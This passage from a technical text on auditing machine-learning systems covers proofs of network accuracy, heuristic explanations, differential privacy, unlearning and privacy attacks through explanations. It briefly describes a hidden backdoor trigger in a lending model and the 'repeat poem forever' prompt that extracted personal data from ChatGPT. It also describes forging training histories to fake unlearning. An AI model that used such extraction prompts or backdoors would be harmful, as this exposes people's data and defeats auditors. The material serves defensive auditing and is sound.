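Other parts of the network contribute very little. One part makes attention depend on the order of the numbers, and when the researchers set it to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. The direct path bypasses the attention head and slightly adjusts the scores based only on the last number. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000.

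So far this is an ordinary mechanistic explanation. It fits the measurements, but an auditor can't tell from "very little" how many wrong answers the minor parts might cause.

### The theorem and its two parts

The theorem that Gross and colleagues prove about each network has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where t is an input, l is the correct answer, M(t) is the network's answer and f is a score. E is the average over a specified distribution of inputs and correct answers, and b is the guaranteed minimum. In their experiments every input is equally likely, and f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average is simply the network's accuracy.

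The proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from a network's weights. The argument proves that for any network of this design, whatever its weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a valid lower bound b on its accuracy.

The simplest such program tries all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, and the accompanying argument is trivial. But the program needs no understanding of the network, and it quickly becomes impossible to run as the number of inputs grows.

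### Replacing the check of every input

A shorter program can use the fact that the attention head outputs a weighted average of whatever it copies. This means a mixture of wrong numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. The program can therefore replace the input 12, 50, 49, 20 with simpler inputs that keep the largest and last numbers and fill the remaining places with a single repeated number, such as 12, 50, 12, 20 and 49, 50, 49, 20. If the network gives the right answer for all of these simpler inputs, it must also give the right answer for the original.

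The program now has to consider only combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other number. There are 87,360 of these, each with a few versions depending on how often the other number appears. The program assumes the order most likely to cause a mistake instead of testing each order separately. This only slightly lowers the accuracy it can prove, because order hardly affects these networks. It calculates the products of the network's weight matrices once and reuses them, so each case needs very little arithmetic.

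Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values (here 64). They estimate that it takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than the 2⁴⁷ needed to try every input. On average, it guarantees an accuracy of 95.31%. This is lower than the networks' true accuracy because, when a simpler input fails the test, the program has to count every input that depends on it as wrong.

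Sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation to avoid checking the combinations of three numbers. Since numbers well below the largest get almost no attention, the program can treat them all alike. It picks a gap, say 5, and assumes that every number at least 5 below the largest does as much harm as the worst of them. It counts an input as wrong if any number falls inside the gap, as 49 does in the example. With a gap of 5, this rule counts 23% of all inputs as wrong, even those the network gets right.

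These proofs also save work by finding the worst case of each part of the network separately, which can make the guarantee much too low. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rivals is the sum of contributions from two parts, and both contributions depend on the largest number. For one value of that number the parts contribute 0 and 10, and for another they contribute 10 and 0. The lead is 10 either way, but adding the separate worst cases gives 0, because they can't occur together. If the researcher knows that the second part depends almost entirely on the largest number, she can add its average for each value of that number to the first part before looking for the worst case, which gives the correct lead of 10. In the experiments, this step doubled the guarantee.

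These are the average results for the 151 networks:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude bound on the direct path | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The proof in the last row guarantees the right answer for only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. It approximates the direct path by a simple pattern and crudely bounds the effect of whatever the pattern leaves out. A more careful bound, with the same approximation, guarantees the right answer for 63.3% of inputs. The networks and the explanation are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the proof handles a part that barely affects the answers.

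### Why small errors compound

Researchers who test a circuit usually hold the rest of the network constant. Gross and colleagues instead assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would reduce accuracy the most. This worst-case assumption, which they call pessimal ablation, makes the result a proof.

Leaving one part of a network unexplained may weaken the guarantee only slightly. With average values from these networks, the score for 50 is about 12 points higher than the score for 49 when the input is 12, 50, 49, 20. Suppose a researcher knows only that the direct path can move each score by up to 2.5 points. In the worst case it lowers the score for 50 by 2.5 and raises the score for 49 by 2.5, which still leaves 50 ahead by about 7. If the input is 49, 49, 50, 49, the three 49s together get 47% of the attention and 50 leads by only about 1.5 points, so she can't certify the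 answer, but only 252 inputs have this form.

Unexplained parts do much more damage when they multiply each other. The network's preference for larger numbers comes from a product of four matrices. One simple pattern in this product is about 620 times stronger than the next, so replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. To save the work of multiplying the matrices, Gross and colleagues tried approximating each one separately and assuming that the four small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

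A rough calculation shows how quickly worst-case error outgrows typical error. Each entry in the product of two 32-by-32 matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms are errors of similar size with random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, times as large as one term. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the sum is 32 times as large. Each multiplication therefore increases the ratio of worst-case to typical error by a factor of about 5.7. After three multiplications the ratio is about 180, and after ten it is over 30 million.

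A researcher may be confident that the errors cancel, but to prove it she has to rule out every hidden pattern that would make them add up. Gross and colleagues could do this only by multiplying out the matrices, the computation they were trying to avoid. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer.

### What the auditor can conclude

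If the cubic proof gives a network a guarantee of 95.31%, the network answers correctly on at least that share of the 16,777,216 possible inputs, all counted equally. Unlike the result of a random test, this guarantee doesn't depend on which inputs the auditor happens to sample. As with most robustness verifiers, rounding leaves a small gap in the proof. Gross and colleagues leave closing it to future work but expect existing methods to handle it.

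If the auditor only wants to know the average accuracy, though, she would do better with a random test. If she tried 10,000 random inputs and found eight errors, she could say with 95% confidence that the accuracy is at least 99.85%, which is much closer to the truth than the guarantee.

The proof's advantage is that it checks cases separately, so it can identify particular inputs that the network certainly gets right. If somebody planted a fault that affects 17 inputs, or about one in a million, a random test of 10,000 inputs would miss it 99% of the time. The proof rules out the fault for every certified input, although it could still affect some of the roughly 787,000 others.

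The 95.31% figure doesn't automatically apply to other distributions. If users sent only uncertified inputs, the guaranteed accuracy would be zero. But the auditor can recalculate the guarantee for any distribution over the same inputs by reweighting the cases. Even without the list of cases, if she knows that no input is more than twice as likely in use as in the proof, she can conclude that uncertified inputs make up at most 9.4% of the total, so the accuracy is at least 90.6%. Neither method covers inputs of a new kind, such as a list of five numbers.

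A theorem about the accuracy of the lender's model would be hard even to state, because it would have to specify the correct answer for each applicant. That is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but it isn't yet known which of next year's applicants will repay. A proof could cover past applicants, but the lender can already measure the model's accuracy on them by counting its errors.

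The auditor would do better to choose a score that depends only on the model. Gross and colleagues write that their template works for any aspect of performance that someone can specify formally. For instance, she could try to prove that changing only the applicant's gender alters the decision for at most 1% of possible applications. She couldn't use the template for a requirement such as "treats customers reasonably" until someone defined it exactly. She also couldn't use the proof to assess privacy, which depends on how the lender trained the model.

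### Checking a proof without trusting the explanation

An auditor can rely on one of these proofs without believing the explanation behind it. The mathematical argument holds for any weights, so if the researchers had been wrong about how a network works, the program would have returned a guarantee that was low but still true. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) explicitly require that their program, which takes an explanation as an input, return a valid minimum accuracy whatever that explanation is. Otherwise a provider could submit an explanation that simply claimed an accuracy of 100%.

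Such proofs meet most of the conditions for verifying a property by explanation. The argument establishes that the program's result is sufficient for the property. The auditor can check the argument once and then run the program herself on any network of the same design. She doesn't need a separate test of faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation tends to give a weaker guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that when a proof replaced the attention calculation with its dominant pattern, the guarantee was usually stronger for networks in which that pattern was more dominant.

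The auditor still needs access to the weights and has to confirm that the ones she checked are the ones in use. A provider that wants to keep its weights secret might instead commit to them and prove cryptographically that it ran the program correctly, as in the *ExpProof* system for LIME.

### Longer inputs and other kinds of network

Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, some of which had to pick the largest of five, ten or twenty numbers. With twenty numbers there are 64²⁰ possible inputs, and trying them all would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%, which is the paper's strongest result because checking every input is infeasible.

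These networks lack the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers that most transformers have alongside attention. An MLP layer has many simple units whose output is not proportional to their input, which makes the layer hard to summarise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with one such layer, 512 units and roughly 200,000 weights. Its task was to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours, where 40 + 30 = 11.

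They found that the MLP layer approximates an integral. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the main calculation is close to

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, k is one of a few frequencies that the network has learnt, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is highest when c is the correct sum. Each unit in the layer contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve, and the sum of the rectangles approximates the integral, as in a school calculus exercise.

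With this explanation, Yip and colleagues can put an upper limit on the layer's error for all inputs at once. After they separate out a simpler part of the calculation, the slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2. The curve therefore stays close to the top of each rectangle across the rectangle's width, whatever a, b and c are. Adding up these limits takes time proportional to the number of weights in the layer and doesn't require running the network on any input.

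The resulting limits were between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. The limits are so loose because some stretches of the curve have too many rectangles and others have too few, and Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to account for how these errors cancel. The limits also cover only this layer's approximation, so they don't guarantee that the whole network gives the right answers. An auditor who wanted that guarantee could try all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

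Wu and colleagues proved guarantees for whole networks on the task of combining two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Their program uses the explanation to construct an idealised version of the network. For each pair, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised version and an upper bound on how much the real network's scores can differ. If the lead is too large for that difference to overturn, the real network must also be right.

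The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks Wu and colleagues trained. It ran three times as fast as trying every pair, but that matters little with only 14,400 pairs. The proofs were more useful for judging explanations. Two earlier groups had published conflicting accounts of how these networks work, and Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful guarantee from either. Wu and colleagues' own explanation combines elements of both, and the guarantees are good evidence that it is more complete, at least for the networks where the guaranteed accuracy is high.

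### Can such proofs scale?

The case that these proofs can scale rests partly on the networks that pick the largest of twenty numbers, where the proof stayed short as the number of possible inputs grew enormously. Gross and colleagues also reused the same kinds of proof on hundreds of networks without studying each one from scratch. They attribute the obstacles they met to gaps in their understanding of the networks. For example, they couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, partly because they don't know how the weights do the copying so compactly. If they are right, better interpretation methods should lead to better proofs.

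However, the experiments made the inputs longer without making the networks much larger. The network for twenty numbers has one layer and fewer than 9,000 weights. Errors compound with depth, but every network in these three papers has only one layer of attention or hidden units. Even at this size, the average guarantee fell from 95% to 88% as the number of inputs rose from four to twenty, while the networks' accuracy stayed above 99%. Gross and colleagues point out that engineers have formally verified very few large software projects, none of them comparable to a large transformer.

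Another approach is to change the network to make proofs about it easier. In the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross said the biggest problems involve randomness, such as many small numbers in a network that roughly cancel out. It is hard to prove that they have no effect in the worst case. He was advising projects that try to suppress this noise through further training.

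*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists one such forthcoming paper, by Louis Jaburi, Ronak Mehta, Soufiane Noubir and Gross, on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still describe getting informative guarantees for much larger models as an open problem. If fine-tuning works, the certificate will apply only to the modified network, so a provider would have to deploy that version and accept any loss of performance.

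### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that such proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's essay *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, released alongside the paper, argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that are irrelevant to the behaviour in question. It is also generally hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it.

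ARC proposes to assume that there is no pattern unless somebody has pointed one out, and make the best estimate on that basis. It calls the result a heuristic explanation. If 32 small errors with unknown signs are added together, a proof has to allow for a total 32 times the size of one error, but the heuristic estimate of the typical total is about 5.7 times that size. ARC applied this approach to the network that picks the largest number, following roughly the same steps as the cubic proof, and got estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees.

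To measure how good a heuristic explanation is, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise, both in bits. One is how many details of the explanation just happened to be so, and the other is how surprising the behaviour remains once the explanation is known. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which always outputs TRUE:

| What someone has noticed | Estimated chance of TRUE | Total surprise |
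|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 75% | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 78% | 107.17 bits |
| One half is the exact negation of the other | 100% | 23 bits |

With no explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible inputs is like a coin toss that came up TRUE, which gives 256 bits of surprise in total. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate makes the behaviour less surprising. The last explanation accounts for the behaviour completely, because either a statement or its negation must be true, and unlike the previous two, it is also a proof.

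The example also shows why a heuristic estimate is weaker evidence than a proof. The estimates of 75% and 78% were reasonable given what someone had noticed, but both were too low, and they could change only when somebody found more structure. Such estimates can also be too high if the undiscovered structure causes failures. The accuracy of a heuristic estimate depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for structure, so an auditor can't give it a margin of error as she could an estimate from a random sample.

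This matters most if the provider may be hiding something. Suppose the lender's model contains a trigger that approves any application with a particular combination of postcode and income. Researchers who don't know about the trigger can still prove a guarantee that is true, though it may be low. If they make a heuristic estimate instead, they will assume there is no trigger, and the estimate may be too favourable. ARC hopes to find such backdoors by fitting the explanation while the model is being trained, which an outside auditor could do only with the provider's cooperation.

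## Privacy: what a trained model can and cannot show

The lender also tells the auditor that its model protects customers' privacy. This could mean that it trained the model with differential privacy, that the model has not memorised identifiable records, or that the system neither uses nor infers sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a model trained with differential privacy can still treat people differently because of their ethnicity.

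As with gender, the auditor can check whether the model uses ethnicity by testing it on pairs of applications that differ only in ethnicity. A model can also infer an attribute it never receives, as the chest X-ray networks did with patients' sex, and its explanations may then reveal that attribute to others. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that infers a person's race or gender from an explanation. According to *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), nobody yet knows how differentially private training affects such attacks.

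### Differential privacy

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from randomness in the procedure. If δ is zero and ε is 1, seeing the trained model changes the odds that a person was in the data by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.72. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Alice was in the data could become at most 73% sure. A small positive δ, such as 10⁻⁵, allows for rare results that reveal more.

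Being in a dataset can itself be sensitive, for instance if it contains only people who have defaulted. Trying to work out who was in the training data is called membership inference. With δ at zero, these are the limits on what any attack can achieve:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Most members an attack can identify with a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
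| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 2% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The auditor therefore learns almost nothing from the words "differentially private" unless the lender also states ε. At ε = 8, the guarantee does not rule out an attack that is nearly always right, even if no known attack does that well.

For a given ε, differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows and whatever method they use, but it covers only the effect of a person's own record. If a lender's data show that people with three phone contracts usually default, the model will predict that Alice, who has three, is likely to default, whether or not her record was in the data. Differential privacy therefore doesn't prevent someone from using a model to infer sensitive facts about people.

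The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). At each training step, it limits how much any one record can move the weights and then adds random noise. This makes the model less accurate. In Ben Hmida and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, accuracy fell by between 2.5% and 10% at values of ε between 8 and 10.

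### Two procedures with the same result

Suppose two lenders have identical data about a branch, and each publishes a model that consists of one number, the count of past customers who defaulted. One lender publishes the exact count, 83. The other adds random noise to its count. The noise has a 46% chance of being 0 and a 17% chance each of being 1 or −1, and each further step away from zero is 2.72 times less likely. This time the noise is 0, so the second lender also publishes 83. The noisy procedure is differentially private with ε = 1, because one person's record changes the true count by at most 1.

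An attacker knows of 82 other defaulters at the branch and wonders whether Alice is the 83rd. If the attacker knows that the count is exact, a count of 83 proves that she is. If the attacker knows that the count is noisy, the same count is only 2.72 times as likely with Alice among the defaulters as without her, so a 50% suspicion that she defaulted rises to 73%.

A differentially private training procedure and a non-private one could produce neural networks with identical weights. Every explanation of the two models would then be the same, including the gradient maps, the closest counterfactuals and even a complete mechanistic account, although only one procedure has the privacy guarantee. An explanation that established the guarantee for one model would also establish it for the other, where it is false. Identical weights are practically impossible for a large network, but the argument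 only requires them to be conceivable. Differential privacy therefore cannot be tested by examining the trained model, and the auditor needs evidence about the training.

The procedure still matters to the auditor, even if the lender will release only this model and she only wants to know what this model leaks. In the example of the count, how much the number 83 reveals about Alice depends on how likely the lender was to publish 83 without her data, and nobody can tell that from the number alone.

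The reply works better for leaks that are visible in the model's output. If a language model prints Alice's address and account number, the auditor has found a leak, however the provider trained the model. A model trained without differential privacy doesn't necessarily leak, either. A procedure with no randomness can be differentially private only if no single record ever changes its result, so the ordinary way of fitting a scorecard isn't differentially private. But a scorecard with three whole-number weights, fitted to 100,000 customers, probably reveals next to nothing about any of them. So an auditor who cares only about this model can reasonably search it for leaks, but she still has to know how the lender trained it to rule out leaks to every possible attacker.

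### Deleting someone's data

A similar problem arises when a customer asks the lender to delete her data, as the EU's data protection law allows. Deleting her record from the database doesn't remove its effect on the model. The lender can retrain the model from scratch without her record, which is called exact unlearning, or adjust the weights to approximate the result of retraining.

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that an auditor can't verify either kind of unlearning from the weights. Each training step usually changes the weights by the average of the changes computed from each record in a small batch. Suppose a model has one weight, and the three records in a batch give changes of 2, 4 and 6, so the weight moves by 4. If the 6 came from Alice's record, the lender can look for a batch without her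 record that moves the weight by the same amount, such as one with changes of 3, 4 and 5. If it finds a replacement for every batch that included her record, it has a plausible training history that never uses her record and ends with the same weights. If unlearning means having weights that the lender could have reached without Alice's record, the lender has now unlearned it without changing the model.

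Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, replacing batches of 1,000 images. The replacements reproduced the original training steps with an error of about 10⁻⁶. When the replacements came from a pool of only 1,000 images, the error was still less than 10⁻⁴. Forging also undermines training logs, which record the batches and the weights after each step, because an auditor checks a log by repeating steps and allows for small differences between computers. A provider that wants to fake unlearning already has a genuine log, so it only has to replace the batches that contain Alice's data.

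These experiments forged individual steps in one small network, and Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter check might detect their attack. Still, if the same weights can come from data with or without a particular record, the weights can't show which data the provider used. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a provider's only auditable claim is that it ran a particular algorithm, and they compare this to differential privacy, which is also a guarantee about an algorithm.

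*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that comparisons with a retrained model generally can't be audited, and instead proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs, which gives the auditor something to measure. But a model can resemble a retrained one even if the provider removed no data, so the test is better evidence of what the model reveals than of whether the provider removed anything.

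An auditor can also test the unlearning algorithm itself. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) do this in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* by running training and unlearning repeatedly. In each run, they pick half of a set of candidate batches at random, train on these and the rest of the data, and then unlearn the chosen batches. They then try to tell from the final model which batches they picked.

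The parameter ε limits how easily anyone can distinguish the unlearned model from one that never had the data. There are 252 ways to pick five of ten candidate batches, so if unlearning were perfect, the auditor would guess all five correctly in only one of every 252 runs on average. If she were right half the time over many runs, their theorem would imply an ε of at least about 2.76.

On image and text data, the test gave very small lower bounds on ε for algorithms with a mathematical guarantee, consistent with their claims. For common methods without a guarantee, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. An ε of 50 would let the odds change by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is no protection. The test can therefore show that an algorithm is bad, but a small lower bound doesn't prove that it protects privacy. The auditor also has to confirm that the lender used the tested algorithm on its real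 model.

### Looking for memorised records

One way to measure whether a model has memorised a record is to train it with and without that record. If a model trained on Alice's record gives a 98% chance to what she actually did, and the same model trained without it gives 55%, the extra 43 percentage points come from her record, not from general patterns in the data.

Retraining a model without each record in turn usually takes too much computation, so researchers estimate a record's influence by approximating how an output would change if that record were missing. Some methods explain a prediction by returning the records that influenced it most. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that these methods often return a training record to explain the model's prediction for that same record. Mislabelled records can influence predictions for a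 large share of possible inputs, and unusual records, including those of minorities, tend to have more influence. If one customer's record dominates the model's output for that customer, the auditor has good evidence that the model has memorised that record.

A low influence score is much weaker evidence. Suppose Alice applied twice and both applications are in the data. Removing either one hardly changes the model, so both get low scores, even if the model has memorised her details.

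Researchers can also look for where a language model stores a memorised text. They start with a passage the model can recite, switch off groups of internal units, and check which groups stop the recital without harming the model's other output. This can confirm that particular units help to produce the passage, and it may suggest how to suppress it. But the search has to start from a passage that somebody already suspects, so it can't list everything the model has memorised. Switching off the units may also block only one way of producing the passage, so a different prompt may still retrieve it.

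Memorised text can also stay hidden until someone tries a strange prompt. Szyller cites work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023), who asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever and got names, email addresses and phone numbers. An auditor who had asked only ordinary questions could easily have missed this.

Testing more records helps only up to a point. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 records at random from a training set of 10 million, tries to extract each one and fails every time. She can be 95% confident that her method would succeed on fewer than about 0.03% of the records, but that could still be nearly 3,000 people. A better method might extract more. The test also requires the training data, which a lender may refuse to hand over for privacy reasons.

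### What explanations give away

Explanations can help an auditor look for privacy leaks, but they can also cause them. The clearest case is a method that explains a decision by showing influential training records, which directly discloses those records. Shokri and colleagues could use well-chosen queries to reconstruct almost an entire dataset from these explanations when the data had many features.

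They also tested whether gradients reveal membership in the training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so the model's output often changes less around those records than around others. Their attack therefore classifies someone as a member if the gradient's values vary little across features. Half the people it classified were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

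| Data | Model's accuracy on training records | Accuracy on other records | Did the gradient attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photos, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photos, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census income | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack worked only where the model was much more accurate on its training records than on others, but such a gap wasn't enough on its own. On photos, gradients varied so much between images that membership made no visible difference. In tests on artificial data, gradients barely correlated with membership when there were fewer than about 100 features. The gradients of a lender's model with eight inputs might therefore reveal little to this attack.

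Shokri and colleagues also found no sign that explanations help an attacker who already knows how far the model's prediction is from the true answer. Explanations probably help an attacker most when the lender withholds the model's scores and sends only a decision and its reasons.

The attack did no better than guessing when it used SmoothGrad's averaged gradients. Seven years later, Ben Hmida and colleagues reported that a stronger attack, using only SmoothGrad explanations, identified 10.4% of members on one of the same photo datasets, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With Integrated Gradients, it identified 4.9% of members on that dataset, 16.4% on the other photo dataset and 43.5% on a dataset of traffic signs.

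These figures need some caution because the attackers had part of the model's training data, though this seems to matter little for Integrated Gradients, where the rate was 5.2% when the attackers' data did not overlap with the model's. A bigger concern is that Ben Hmida and colleagues trained the attack with members from one distribution and non-members from another. The attack may therefore have learnt partly to recognise unfamiliar kinds of image, whether or not the model had trained on them. When they took both groups from the same distribution, the rates for seven explanation methods were between 0.07% and 0.52%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

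They also tried to reduce the leakage by changing the methods' settings, removing extreme or very small scores, and adding noise. For Integrated Gradients, the rate fell from 4.9% to 0.3% on one photo dataset, but only from 43.5% to 15.9% on traffic signs. They present these as practical defences without a formal guarantee. They chose the settings by testing against their own attack, so a different attack might do better. They measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so a chart that is the same for every applicant would get a perfect score.

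Explanations can also reveal the model itself. The linear model that scores applicants by 3a + 4b − 5 has the gradient (3, 4) everywhere. Anyone who receives that gradient with the score at (3, 2), which is 12, can work out the −5 and recover the whole formula from one answer. From scores alone, they would need three answers, or 21 for a model with 20 inputs.

The closest counterfactual also reveals a linear model's decision boundary, as in Yadav and colleagues' one-query audit. A competitor can copy the model using the same answer that an auditor uses to check it.

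The review *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) points out that someone can still copy a differentially private model by querying it. Differentially private training also doesn't protect a new applicant's details, because they were never in the training data. In some cases an attacker can reconstruct these details from the applicant's Shapley scores.

### What private explanations cost

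If a model is differentially private, an explanation computed only from that model can't weaken the guarantee. Anyone who has the weights can compute the explanation, so it contains no more information about any one person than the weights do.

Many explanations also use other data. SHAP needs background cases, which may be real customers' records, and some methods explain a decision by showing similar examples. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested ProtoDash, which selects representative examples from a dataset. Training the model with DP-SGD at ε = 8 reduced the attack's success against ProtoDash only from 14.9% to 13.8%. The problem with their choice of non-members may affect these figures too.

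Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, designed a method that protects such additional data. Like LIME, it fits a linear formula to the model's outputs near an applicant. It does this in small steps and adds noise to each, so that no single record in the data has much effect on the formula. Ignoring logarithms, their limit on the resulting error is proportional to

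√n / (mε),

where n is the number of features and m the number of records. Halving ε therefore doubles the limit, and the lender needs twice as many records to bring it back down.

Each explanation also uses up part of a total privacy budget. Patel and colleagues make the budget last longer by reusing earlier explanations for similar applicants and by stopping the calculation early. With 100 million records, cutting the calculation from 10,000 steps to 1,000 raises the error limit from 0.19 to 0.22 but uses less than a third as much of the budget. Once the budget is gone, the lender can only build new explanations from old ones. This seriously restricts an auditor who wants to request thousands of explanations.

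Patel and colleagues found that making a model more private made its explanations worse. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) reports that explanations of private and non-private models are largely uncorrelated. This doesn't prove that the private models' explanations are wrong, because noisy training produces a different model, which may use its inputs differently. But *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a study that found a severe loss of faithfulness in explanations across many kinds of model and data. Another review, *Taming the Triangle* (2023), describes evidence of a three-way trade-off between privacy, explanation quality and accuracy.

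Private explanations are also harder to audit. A differentially private method adds random noise, so it gives a different explanation each time, even for the same applicant. One remedy for cherry-picked explanations is for the lender to disclose its random seeds, so that the auditor can rerun the method and get the same result. But anyone who knows the seed can subtract the noise, which removes the privacy protection.

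The conflict is sharpest when the lender sends explanations to the public, for example to every applicant it refuses. An auditor who has agreed to keep the material confidential can receive the exact explanations and the seeds, and publish only her verdict. The lender must then trust her, and the public must trust them both. A cryptographic proof could reduce the need for that trust, as with proofs that a lender ran LIME correctly.

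### Evidence about the training

Privacy accounting gives an auditor better evidence of differential privacy than explanations do. It calculates an upper limit on ε from the training recipe, including how strictly the recipe limits each record's effect, how much noise it adds and how many steps it takes. If each of 1,000 steps has an ε of 0.01, simple addition gives a total limit of 10. A more precise theorem, which uses the fact that the worst case rarely happens at every step, lowers the limit to about 1.6 with a δ of 10⁻⁵.

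The calculation has to include everything the lender releases from the same data. If the lender retrains the model every month with ε = 1 and publishes each version, after a year the total for a customer whose record was always included could be as high as 12. That allows the odds to change by a factor of more than 160,000. The calculation also assumes that the lender followed the procedure correctly. If a programming error halves the noise, the lender will still report the same number, but it will be wrong.

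Empirical privacy audits can catch such errors. The auditor creates artificial records, known as canaries, and decides at random which ones go into the training data. She then tries to tell from the trained model which ones the lender used. If δ is zero, the definition of differential privacy implies that

ε ≥ ln(share of included canaries she identifies / share of excluded canaries she wrongly flags).

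If the auditor identifies 50% of the included canaries and wrongly flags 1% of the others, then, ignoring sampling error, ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. This would refute a claim that ε is 1. Older audits of this kind needed many training runs, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite a method by Thomas Steinke and colleagues (2023) that plants many canaries at once and needs only one run.

The formula gives a valid lower bound on ε only if the members were chosen at random. The attack on traffic signs identified 43.5% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would imply an ε of at least 6 if the formula applied. But the members and non-members may have differed in other ways, so these figures do not establish that bound.

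If the auditor identifies only 2% of the included canaries and wrongly flags 1% of the excluded ones, she can say that ε is at least 0.7. The true value could be 0.7 or 50, because a better attack might distinguish the two groups much more accurately. The number of canaries also limits the lower bound she can show. With 1,000 excluded canaries and no false alarms, she can be 95% confident only that her false-alarm rate is below 0.3%. Even with a perfect attack, she could then show only that ε is at least about 5.8.

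A cryptographic proof of training instead shows whether the lender followed its stated procedure. The lender commits to its data and settings before training, and afterwards proves that running the procedure on them produced these weights, without having to show the auditor the data. The proof also has to cover how the lender generated the random numbers, so that the lender can't choose convenient noise. Committing early to the data and batch order would also make forgery much harder, because the lender could no longer look for replacement batches after seeing the original steps.

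Szyller warns that such proofs scale poorly. An alternative is to train the model inside secure hardware that certifies which code ran, but someone still has to inspect the code, and the hardware can't verify the quality of the data. If the data are bad, the result is what he calls "attested garbage". He sees promise in combining less computationally demanding, probabilistic checks of training logs with small amounts of cryptography.

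| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy accounting | ε is no higher than a stated value, if the lender followed the recipe | Whether the lender followed it |
| Empirical privacy audit | ε is at least a certain value, with a stated level of confidence | How much higher ε is |
| Proof of training | The stated procedure produced these weights from the committed data | Whether the procedure is private, and whether the data are what the lender claims |

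Together, accounting and a proof of training can certify an upper limit on ε for one training run. An empirical audit is still worth doing, because a lower bound on ε above the certified limit would reveal a mistake in the calculation, the code or the proof.

None of this covers what the lender does outside that run. The lender could first train a model without noise on the same customers' data, then use it to choose the settings for the private one. If Alice asks for her data to be deleted, the lender can prove that it retrained its model without her record, but not that it destroyed every copy of the old model.

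## Resilience and the audit of a deployed system

The lender's remaining claim is that its system is resilient. To check it, an auditor has to examine far more than the model.

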